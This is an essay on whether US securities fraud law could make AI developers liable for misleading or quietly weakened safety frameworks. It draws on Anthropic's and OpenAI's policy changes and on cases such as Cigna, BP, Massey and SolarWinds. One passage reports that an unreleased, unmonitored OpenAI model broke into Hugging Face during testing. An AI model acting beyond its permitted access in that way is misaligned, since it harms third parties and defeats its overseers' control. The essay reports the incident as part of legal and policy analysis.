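# Securities Fraud Law and Changes to AI Safety Policies

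## What the rule prohibits and why it might reach AI safety policies

Securities fraud law is the part of US law that punishes people and companies for deceiving investors. Its main rule is Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. The rule covers deception about anything important to an investor, such as revenue, a drug trial or the way a company manages a danger. Since 2023, many of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on severe risks from those models, and investors can read them. This raises the questions of whether a misleading safety policy can amount to securities fraud, and whether a developer that weakens its policy takes a legal risk by not disclosing the change or the reasons for it.

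A policy of this kind, called a safety framework, is a developer's published account of how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own. By December 2025 twelve had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

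Under most frameworks, the developer names a capability that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close to having it, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and limits what users can get out of it. Many developers also commit to halt deployment or development if those protections are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. All twelve include provisions for updating the policy, so every company has told the public that its framework may change.

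### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic made a far-reaching change to its safety policy on 24 February 2026. In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The version in force just before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was more explicit. Anthropic described it as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to hold the risks to an acceptable level.

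Version 2.2 also said what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind. It would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. If a model still in training matched one that already needed the stricter security standard, the policy said, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that standard. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps only rarely.

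In a footnote, however, Anthropic made an exception. It might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organization GovAI, that the 2023 framework had confined the exception to an "extreme emergency."

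Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the "public commitment" or the general promise to pause. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, from those the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For very capable models, it still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its close competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs.

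Anthropic published its reasons in the same document. It described a collective action problem in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old framework gave the company an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because such a finding could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

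Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because it weakened promises about the future without lowering any protection already in place. For instance, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights moved from the company's commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic defended the weaker promises at length. Williams and Freund also noticed that nuclear and radiological risks had disappeared from the list of dangers, and the new policy did not explain why. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the date it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log, but it does not promise to give reasons.

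Williams and Freund also observe that many readers took the pause promise as binding despite the footnote, and they say Anthropic "failed to correct that impression." This observation may matter more for securities law, because an investor who felt deceived could challenge the old policy as well as the change, arguing that the company had let readers mistake a conditional promise for a firm one.

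A company that gives up a promise to pause can still pause. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The framework then in force was version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which keeps the February reasoning and the division between company plans and industry recommendations. The investor lost an assurance about the company's future conduct in February, but that conduct may or may not change.

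OpenAI had already reserved a similar freedom. In April 2025 it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Under the full *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, share information to support that claim, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The last condition is a small, self-imposed disclosure duty, so a quiet adjustment would contradict something OpenAI had told the public, including its investors.

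More revisions are coming, and some may tighten the rules. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision partly to OpenAI's conclusion that its coming Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level of hacking ability. The other reason was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company now requires a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company was still judging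 Astra by the existing framework.

### What Rule 10b-5 forbids

Congress prohibited deception in securities dealing in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and Rule 10b-5 puts the prohibition into detail. The rule has three parts, which Atleson, Walker and Forni (2026), in *AI Claims and Disclosures*, a briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, set out:

- No one may use a "device, scheme or artifice to defraud."
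- No one may make "any untrue statement of a material fact," or leave out a material fact that the statements made need if they are not to mislead, given the circumstances.
- No one may engage in a practice that "would operate as a fraud or deceit upon any person."

All three apply only "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security." A security is a share, bond or similar investment, whether or not it trades on an exchange.

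The part of the rule about statements is the most relevant to safety frameworks, because a framework consists of statements. A company can violate this part with a falsehood or with a half-truth, which is literally accurate but misleading because of what it leaves out. The wording of this part does not cover pure omissions, in which a company's silence makes no earlier or accompanying statement misleading.

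To see what a claimant has to prove, suppose a developer tells potential shareholders that outside experts test every model before release, when in fact it skipped the test for its last two models.

The claim is a misstatement because it was untrue when the developer made it. The misstatement must also be material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably think it important given everything else known about the company. Finally, fraud requires scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about deceiving. If the executives knew of the skipped tests, a claimant has a strong argument for scienter. If a manager had assured them that the tests took place, and they had no reason to doubt it, the statement is still false but the fraud claim probably fails.

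The statement must also have a connection with a purchase or sale. That is easy to show when the developer makes the claim in a pitch to investors, and harder when the claim appears only in a policy on its website, written for regulators, customers and the public. Atleson and colleagues read this element broadly. They advise that "virtually every public statement by the company" may qualify, because investors may rely on what a company announces. They are lawyers warning corporate clients, who have good reason to be careful, and their reading fits a company whose shares trade constantly better than one that sells shares in occasional private rounds.

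A private plaintiff must also prove that they relied on the misstatement in deciding to buy or sell, that they lost money, and that the misstatement caused the loss (loss causation). In the hypothetical case, an investor whose shares fell because a rival launched a better product could not prove loss causation, because the false statement did not cause the loss.

The SEC, federal prosecutors and investors can all enforce the rule. The SEC can bring civil cases without proving that any investor relied on the statement or lost money. Federal prosecutors can charge willful violations as crimes. Investors can sue for damages, often as a class, under a right of action that the rule's text does not mention but courts have read into it. A model's users have no claim under the rule if they neither bought nor sold securities, even if they trusted the developer's promises, and the same is true of a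 city that a dangerous model puts at risk.

Rule 10b-5 prohibits misleading investors, so it can put pressure on safety policies only through what companies tell investors. Its main limit is that it does not set a safety standard or forbid a company to weaken a policy. A developer could delete its entire framework, announce the deletion accurately, and commit no securities fraud by doing so. The announcement would even help the developer, because investors who know that a promise has been withdrawn can no longer claim to be relying on it.

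### The argument for an indirect duty to explain

An explanation duty is a legal requirement to give reasons for a change of policy. Some statutes impose such duties, but Rule 10b-5 contains none. The case for an indirect one is that the threat of fraud liability could have a similar effect, and it takes five premises:

1. Safety statements can be false. Frameworks, and what developers tell people about following them, contain at least some claims definite enough for evidence to contradict.
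2. Those statements are material. A reasonable investor would care whether a developer will hold back a model, or whether it runs the tests it describes.
3. An unexplained change can mislead. If a developer weakens a commitment and leaves investors with the old impression, or with a false idea of why it acted, what it has told them becomes a half-truth.
4. The rule reaches private developers as well as those with shares on a stock exchange.
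5. Enforcement is likely enough to alter conduct. Executives and their lawyers expect a real chance of a lawsuit or an SEC case, and they act on it.

If all five premises hold, a developer that weakens its framework has a legal reason to announce the change and explain it honestly, although no law requires it to. If any premise fails, that reason weakens or disappears for the developers or statements affected. Each premise therefore needs to be tested separately, and some start out stronger than others.

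The rule's application to private companies seems the best supported, since the text covers "any security." This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when they revised their safety policies in 2025 and 2026. The SEC has already applied the securities laws to AI claims in a private fundraising. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping-app company Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers completed nearly all of them by hand.

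The evidence on enforcement is mixed. Atleson and colleagues count more investor lawsuits over AI disclosures in each year since 2023, but they say these suits do not seem more likely than others to survive a motion to dismiss, an early request that a judge throw out the complaint. The cases they describe also concern what AI products could do or who was doing the work. A suit over a broken safety promise would be different, and a developer's lawyers might reasonably discount the legal risk.

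The argument depends most on the premise about unexplained changes, which has the least support in the rule's text. Courts agree that a company must correct a statement that was untrue when made. They disagree, as Atleson and colleagues note, on whether it must update one that was true when made but has since become outdated. A developer that posts its new framework with an accurate change log has told investors what is different. It must also explain why only if omitting the reason makes something it said misleading, and in many cases the omission will not.

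Some investors may have welcomed the end of a promise that could have kept a profitable model off the market, so the change could be material to them as good news. But this matters only if the original statements can be false, and the frameworks vary widely in how testable their statements are. A court could compare a company's conduct with a statement such as "We will pause training" until a named security standard is in place. Anthropic describes the safety goals it now publishes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals," which a plaintiff would find much harder to prove false.

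## Which safety statements are specific enough to be false

Much of what companies publish about safety is too vague for evidence to contradict. Lawyers call a statement actionable if it can support a claim once the investor proves the other elements. Judges often decide whether a statement is actionable on a motion to dismiss, when they assume that the investor's factual allegations are true. A developer whose safety statements are vague enough can therefore win before anyone looks at its internal records.

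### Puffery, aspiration and fact

Puffery is a statement too vague or promotional for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do." An aspirational statement describes what a company hopes to achieve or how it would like its staff to behave. Courts often reject claims over both, but an aspiration can be precise. A developer that hopes to halve the number of successful attacks on its safeguards has named a figure but has not said it will reach it. A statement of present or past fact describes what the company does or has done. A developer's statement that an outside laboratory tested its model in May is false if no outside laboratory tested the model that month.

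The health insurer Cigna benefited from this distinction in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Cigna had told investors in its annual report for 2013 that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements" and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. Its ethics pamphlet contained the phrase "a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do." Between April 2014 and December 2015, the agency that oversees Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, sent Cigna more than 75 notices of compliance failures. In January 2016 the agency concluded that Cigna had "substantially failed to comply" with its requirements and suspended enrollment in the company's Medicare plans. Cigna's share price fell from $140.13 to $135.85 over the next four days.

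The court ruled against the investors and called the ethics pamphlet a textbook example of puffery. It thought the statements in the annual reports were too tentative and generic for a reasonable investor to read as an assurance that Cigna was obeying the rules, especially because Cigna had surrounded them with warnings that the rules were numerous and could change.

The judges contrasted Cigna's wording with that of Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar-panel maker whose investors had won an earlier appeal in the same court. Jinkosolar had told investors three things an inspector could have checked: that it had installed pollution equipment at its plants, that its environmental teams "are on duty 24 hours," and that no authority had penalized it by the end of 2009.

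Cigna left the sentence about its established policies and procedures out of its next annual report, and the investors pointed to the omission. The Second Circuit gave it no weight because it considered the original sentence tentative as well. By the same reasoning, a developer that quietly deletes a vague assurance from its safety framework probably takes little legal risk, since the assurance never gave investors anything definite to rely on.

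Courts separate the importance of a subject from the importance of a particular statement about it. In an earlier case against an investment bank, summarized by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Second Circuit accepted that a bank's reputation for integrity is "undeniably important" but still dismissed the claims over its general statements about integrity. A claim based on a statement such as "we take catastrophic risk extremely seriously" would probably fail for the same reason, despite the seriousness of the subject.

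Companies can still face securities fraud claims over their codes of conduct after the Cigna decision. Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* describes a later ruling on Signet Jewelers, whose codes of conduct and ethics discussed protections against harassment. Signet argued that Cigna required the court to dismiss the claims over those codes. Judge Colleen McMahon disagreed and held that Cigna had not changed the established law on materiality. Pomerantz represents investors, so it has an interest in reading Cigna narrowly, but the ruling shows that a judge will look at the wording of a code and the facts behind it.

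Courts have begun to apply the same distinctions to AI. One suit against Tesla comes close to a dispute over AI safety because it concerned, in part, the safety of the company's self-driving technology. *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (Jacobsen and Liu, 2026) reports that the court treated projected launch dates as forward-looking statements. The court considered "superhuman" and the wish to "get as close to perfection as possible" vague optimism. However, it found Tesla's statements that safety "bears out in the statistics," and its references to "objective numbers" on the low likelihood of injury, specific enough to be actionable. The court still dismissed the case. An investor who identifies a testable statement must also show that it was false and that the speaker knew so or was reckless.

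A claim can be testable without containing a number. The lender Upstart called its AI model a "fairly magical thing," which a federal court in Ohio considered mere optimism. But the court let investors sue over Upstart's statements that the model had a "significant advantage" over traditional credit scoring and could "respond very dynamically" to changes in the economy (Bloomberg Government, *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies*, 2025). A claim that does contain a number gives investors little basis for a suit if the number is correct. GitLab, a software company, had told the market that "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers." A California court dismissed the suit over this and similar statements in August 2025, holding that they were forward-looking or puffery and that the investor had not shown falsity or intent (Polek, *When AI Puffery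 Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, 2026).

Good evidence from inside a company helps a fraud claim a great deal. Jacobsen and Liu report that in a suit against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, the judge threw out claims over "vague corporate-speak" about the strength of its technology but kept the claim that GigaCloud had falsely said it used AI in its logistics. Nine former employees who had worked on the logistics systems gave information, and the investors described manual calculations and an IT staff of at least 100. Former employees of an AI developer could provide similar evidence if the developer described tests it had not run.

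### Safety claims before a disaster

Industrial accidents have led to cases closer to the subject of safety frameworks. A disaster causes losses that investors can sue over, and the investigations that follow often reveal what the company knew beforehand.

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. BP had for years told investors about its progress on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks in industrial operations. An independent panel had recommended improvements after a fatal explosion at a BP refinery in Texas in 2005. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2014), investors alleged that BP had "repeatedly and falsely assured the market" that it was putting those improvements in place, most notably a comprehensive system for managing its operations. Insurance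 Journal (2012) reported that they also accused BP of promoting its dedication to safety while cutting budgets.

In February 2012 Judge Keith Ellison let investors who had bought BP's US-traded American depositary shares proceed against BP and two of its former executives, but dismissed the claims against eight others. The D&O Diary's *BP Deepwater Horizon Securities Suit, Though Narrowed, Survives Dismissal Motion* (2012) quotes some of his reasons, one of which concerned the former chief executive, Tony Hayward, who had defined his job to include "a special and targeted focus on process safety." This helped the investors argue scienter, because an executive who claims to be watching safety closely can't easily claim that he missed the problems. The heads of AI companies often present themselves as closely focused on safety too.

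BP had also flatly denied retaliating against workers who raised safety concerns, and a flat denial is about as easy to test as a corporate statement can be. Judge Ellison found that the alleged facts "sufficiently, even forcefully" established that BP was knowingly retaliating. In the current version of its framework, Anthropic makes a related promise to protect staff from retaliation if they report violations of the policy.

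BP's statements about process safety were specific enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but in 2014 Judge Ellison refused to let investors who had bought before the explosion sue over them as a class, because he was not satisfied with their method of measuring losses across the group. He did certify a class of investors who had bought in the weeks after the explosion and complained about what BP said of the spill's severity. In June 2016 he granted much of BP's request for judgment without a trial, according to Cornerstone Research's *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*, and the case had settled by February 2017, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. The class settlement is therefore weak evidence that BP paid investors because of its process-safety statements.

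The financial consequences were clearer for Massey Energy, a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine exploded on 5 April 2010, killing 29 miners. After earlier deaths and litigation in 2006, Massey had tried to restore its reputation by stressing its strong commitment to safety in its quarterly and annual SEC filings, according to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represented shareholders. According to the SEC Whistleblower Advocate, a law-firm blog, Massey had called itself an "industry leader in safety" while systematically hiding hundreds of safety violations from federal inspectors. Massey's market value fell by more than $3 billion by late July 2010. In June 2014 a federal court approved a $265 million settlement with the shareholders, which Alpha Natural Resources paid because it had bought Massey.

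On its own, "industry leader in safety" sounds like the kind of boast that courts dismiss, but Massey's conduct gave the investors much stronger evidence against the claim. A court sentenced the former president of one Massey subsidiary to 42 months in prison for his part in a conspiracy to hide safety violations from inspectors. Still, the settlement did not establish that the words were false, and both accounts come from lawyers who represent investors or whistleblowers. Massey may have settled because a jury would have heard about 29 deaths and a cover-up, regardless of how an appeals court might have ruled on the phrase.

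In a later mining case, investors sued Peabody Energy over its statements about its safety practices, a fire at one of its mines, and its ability to reopen that mine. In March 2022 Judge Kevin Castel kept only the claims about the fire. He dismissed the claims about the other statements because they were puffery, protected predictions, or opinions, which have their own legal test, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022). An AI developer's account of a particular security breach or dangerous test result may therefore expose it to more legal risk than a page about its safety culture.

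### SolarWinds and text written for customers

A developer might argue that its safety framework has nothing to do with trading in its shares because it did not write the framework for investors. The SEC's case against SolarWinds tested that argument on a closely comparable document.

SolarWinds sells software that businesses and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. Hackers, probably working for a foreign state, broke into that software and used it to reach SolarWinds' customers. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its head of information security. Much of the case concerned the Security Statement that SolarWinds had posted on its website to reassure customers. In it the company described, among other things, how it restricted employees' access to its systems and what it required of their passwords. The SEC alleged that in practice SolarWinds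 gave many employees far more access than they needed and did not enforce its password rules.

On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer threw out most of the SEC's fraud claims at the motion-to-dismiss stage, including those over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds had praised its security in general terms. But he let the SEC proceed against SolarWinds and Brown over the Security Statement. The company, the subject and the alleged weaknesses were the same throughout, so the outcome depended largely on how specific the wording was. The Security Statement described how SolarWinds controlled access to its systems, and the SEC could compare that description with the company's actual controls.

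SolarWinds also objected that the statement was meant for customers, not investors, but the judge did not accept this. Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds*, a note from a law firm with many technology clients, explains that the company posted the text on its website, where anyone could read it, before its initial public offering and left it there afterwards. Investors deciding whether to buy shares could consult it alongside the company's financial reports, and some would have had good reason to, because a company that sells software to manage other people's networks depends on its reputation for security.

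The ruling helps explain what "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security" requires. A statement can qualify even if it does not mention shares and the company is not selling any at the time. Courts generally ask whether the company made the statement public in a way that would reasonably influence investors, though the intended audience is also relevant. For a company whose shares trade every day, a detailed page on a public website can meet that test, because some investors will read it and others will buy at a price that reflects what those readers learned.

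A safety framework on a listed AI developer's website fits this reasoning well because it is public, detailed and about something the company presents as central to its business. A private developer has no daily share price for the framework to affect, so an investor would want evidence that the framework played some part in a sale, such as the company sending a link to it with its fundraising documents or executives describing it in a meeting.

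When a company posts a document may matter less than how long it leaves the document up. Anthropic has committed to keeping the current version of its framework on its website, along with its past safety roadmaps, which set out its goals. An old version clearly labeled as superseded should create little risk, since readers can see that it no longer applies. The risk comes from presenting a page as current after the company's practice has changed.

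The SEC also sued Brown personally, and the judge let that part of the case continue. Anthropic gives responsibilities similar to Brown's to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework and receives reports of possible violations. An officer who read such a report and then approved a public statement that contradicted it would struggle to deny scienter.

The SEC's allegations never went to trial. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but on 20 November they filed to dismiss the case, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the agency permanently gave up its claims over the alleged conduct, and neither side paid the other's costs. In its public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy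 G. Brown* (2025), the SEC called the dismissal an exercise of its discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission’s position on any other case."

The dismissal did not undo the 2024 ruling. Other judges can follow Judge Engelmayer's reasoning on website text, and private investors can cite it, although one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. The SEC's retreat matters more for the likelihood of enforcement, because a developer's lawyer can reasonably conclude that the agency is less willing to sue companies over their descriptions of internal safeguards than it was in 2023.

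### Predictions, promises and warnings

Safety frameworks mostly concern what a developer will do, and US law gives such statements special protection. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which include plans, goals and predictions. This rule shields a company from liability for those statements if it meets certain conditions.

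A company can use the safe harbor in two main ways. It can identify a statement as forward-looking and attach meaningful warnings about the important factors that might cause a different result. If the warnings are missing or inadequate, it can still escape liability unless the investor proves that the person who made the statement actually knew it was false, and proof of recklessness is not enough.

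Suppose a listed developer writes in January that it expects to finish a new security system by June, but that a shortage of specialists may delay it. If the shortage does delay the system, the warning should protect the developer. Without the warning, an investor would have to prove that the executives knew in January that the system could not be finished by June. Neither protection applies if the developer announces in June that the system is working when engineers have not finished it, because that statement is about the present.

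The statute has large gaps for AI developers. It applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so a private developer raising money from venture capital funds cannot rely on it. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells its shares to the public. The protection applies only in private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case over a prediction that a private investor could not challenge.

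Companies outside the safe harbor can invoke "bespeaks caution," an older doctrine that judges developed. Under this doctrine, a court reads a prediction together with the warnings around it and dismisses the claim if those warnings were specific enough that no reasonable investor would have been misled. A general warning that the future is uncertain is not enough. A company also can't use a warning to present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. For example, a developer would be doing this if it said it "may" sometimes release models before completing its tests when it had done so last month.

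Breaking a promise does not make it false. When a developer writes that it will pause training under certain conditions, it makes a claim about the future and also implies that it currently intends to pause. The implied claim was false if its executives had already decided never to pause, but true if they meant to pause and changed their minds two years later.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause does not show that the earlier promise was false. An investor would need evidence that the company did not mean the promise when it made it, or that it kept repeating the promise after deciding to abandon it. The investor would normally have to get this evidence from internal messages or former employees, and would need enough of it to survive a motion to dismiss before getting access to the company's files.

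### Sorting the sentences of a framework

A safety statement like "we tested this model for its ability to help make biological weapons before release" would be the easiest kind to prove false. Such statements seldom appear in a framework, which mostly sets out what a developer will do. They belong in the reports the developer later publishes about particular models. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, in force since July 2026, contains a few statements of fact among its promises and aims. The table sorts six extracts from it by how likely a court would be to find them actionable if events contradicted them. The ratings are estimates based on the cases above, because no court has ruled on any of these sentences.

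| Extract from Anthropic's framework | Kind of statement | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| "Our previous Risk Report already meets this standard." | Past fact | High on falsity, doubtful on importance |
| Current protections "include classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Present fact | High |
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." | Promise with a deadline | Low to moderate |
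| "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" | Conditional promise | Low |
| "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column" | Prediction with a warning | Low |
| "We will aim to minimize redactions" | Aspiration | Very low |

The sentence about the previous Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers of Anthropic's models, refers to a rule that the company must disclose where it has removed text from the public version. Anyone with the full report could check whether the company had followed this rule. An investor might still lose a lawsuit over an unmarked deletion, because few shareholders would have decided differently about buying shares had they known of it, unless the missing passage was alarming.

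Classifier guards are filters that screen what users ask a model and what it answers. Anthropic compares its present filters with an earlier set, and a company can measure how well each set resists attack. If Anthropic had already weakened its filters below the earlier standard when it published the sentence, the sentence would have been false. The company might reply that the description is part of a promise to maintain or improve its protections and is therefore forward-looking. A judge would probably separate the description from the promise, much as the court in the Tesla case separated launch dates from claims about safety statistics.

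Anthropic will clearly have breached its deadline for Risk Reports if seven months pass without one. But an investor would still have to show that the company never intended to meet the deadline, and a missed date is poor evidence of that. The risk increases if the company later tells investors that it has complied with its framework, because this would be a statement about the past. Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed the framework's main procedures. A critical review could help prove a claim of compliance false, and it would put the executives on notice.

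Anthropic's promise to delay is probably the one that matters most to the public, but it would be among the hardest to enforce through securities fraud law. When Anthropic leads the field, the promise lasts only until the company no longer believes its lead is significant, so an investor would have to prove what the executives believed about their rivals. Anthropic warns in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether the scenario applies.

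Anthropic predicts that it will "continuously meet" certain criteria for its protections against AI help with chemical and biological weapons. It adds that it cannot make guarantees when attackers keep adapting, which resembles the cautious wording that protected Cigna. But a company that expects to keep meeting a standard implies that it meets the standard now. If Anthropic knew on the day of publication that its safeguards fell short, an investor could challenge that implied statement, and the warning about future attackers would not be a defense.

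Anthropic's aim to minimize redactions is nearly immune to a fraud claim. The company lists several acceptable reasons for removing text, including trade secrets and public safety, and does not say how much removal would be too much. An investor might have a case with an internal message ordering staff to redact everything embarrassing, but would have little chance without one.

An investor looking for a false safety statement would therefore do better to start with the Risk Reports. Anthropic promises that these reports will describe the tests it has run on each model they cover, the results, and the protections in place on a stated date. It also promises to track noteworthy changes in its practices after that and report them, generally in the next Risk Report.

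## Whether a safety commitment matters to a reasonable investor

A developer that lies about a safety test commits securities fraud only if the lie is material. Materiality depends on whether a reasonable investor would care about the test, however much other people might care about it. The Supreme Court set the basic standard in a dispute over a shareholder vote and later adapted it to events that may never happen, a category that includes catastrophes caused by AI models.

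### The tests for materiality

TSC Industries asked its shareholders to approve the sale of its assets to National Industries, which already owned about a third of TSC. Northway, a shareholder, sued, claiming that the documents sent to shareholders left out facts about National's influence over TSC. An appeals court sided with Northway and defined material facts as "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important."

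In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a looser definition of materiality and held that an omitted fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable ..." when voting. The shareholder does not have to prove that the fact would have changed the vote, only that it would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations. The Court also phrased the test as whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. It worried that under a lower standard, companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia.

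Asking whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, rather than whether one might, excludes much of what safety frameworks contain. An investor might be curious about which committee reviews a test result, but few would weigh it before buying shares. Materiality also depends on the total mix of information available to investors. If newspapers have already reported in detail that a developer skips its tests, a false denial on its website may add little to that mix.

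The Court applied the same standard to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, and another manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, wanted to buy it. Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, although the two companies had been talking. In December 1978 it announced that Combustion would buy its shares at $46 each. Shareholders who had sold their shares for less after the first denial then sued.

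Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides have agreed on price and structure, since most talks fail. The justices refused to adopt a fixed rule. For uncertain events, they borrowed a formula from an earlier appeals court decision. According to the passage reproduced by Open Textbooks, materiality depends on weighing the "indicated probability" that the event will happen against its "anticipated magnitude." A small chance of a very large gain or loss can therefore be material.

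NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, a teaching text, points out that the Court never said how large the product of probability and magnitude has to be for information to be material. It also warns that hindsight bias may lead jurors who know an event happened to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. This could help investors after an AI accident, because a developer that had honestly put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand would have to defend that estimate to jurors who knew the disaster had happened.

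As a rule of thumb, accountants long treated an error of less than 5% in a financial figure as immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, published in 1999, the SEC's staff accepted 5% as a starting point but warned that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." They listed circumstances in which a smaller error could matter, such as when it hides a regulatory violation or an unlawful transaction. They also told companies to consider any strong market reaction they expected. The bulletin concerns errors in financial statements and does not bind courts, but the Second Circuit found its reasoning persuasive in 2000. An investor suing over a safety pledge could cite it by analogy if the developer argued that the sums involved were too small to be material.

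### Pricing a promise to delay

A hypothetical developer worth $500 billion has pledged not to release any model that exceeds a defined danger threshold until certain safeguards are working. The figures that follow are also invented and cover the next three years.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and the delay required by the pledge would then cost the developer 8% of its value, or $40 billion, through lost sales and a weaker position against rivals. The expected cost of keeping the pledge is 20% of 8%, which is 1.6% of the company's value, or $8 billion.

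Dropping the pledge removes that cost, but some customers may leave, and regulators or courts may act against the company. Releasing models without the safeguards also makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

| Effect of dropping the pledge | Added probability | Loss if it happens | Expected cost, share of value | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | 30% | 3% | 0.9% | $4.5 billion |
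| Regulation and lawsuits | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | $2.5 billion |
| Catastrophe | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% | $2 billion |
| Total | | | 1.8% | $9 billion |

On these numbers, dropping the pledge makes the company worth $1 billion less, or 0.2% of its value. But the result depends heavily on the added chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the total falls to 1.48% and dropping the pledge makes the company worth slightly more. If it is 2%, the total rises to 3% and the company is worth $7 billion less. Dropping the pledge breaks even when the added chance is 0.25%.

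A developer's lawyer would emphasize the 0.2%. An investor's lawyer would answer that this small net figure is the difference between two large sums, and that a reasonable investor would want to know about both. The investor's argument seems better under TSC, since a fact can have actual significance for investors who disagree about whether it is good or bad news. Still, a judge may find it hard to call a pledge important if the investor's own expert puts its net value close to zero.

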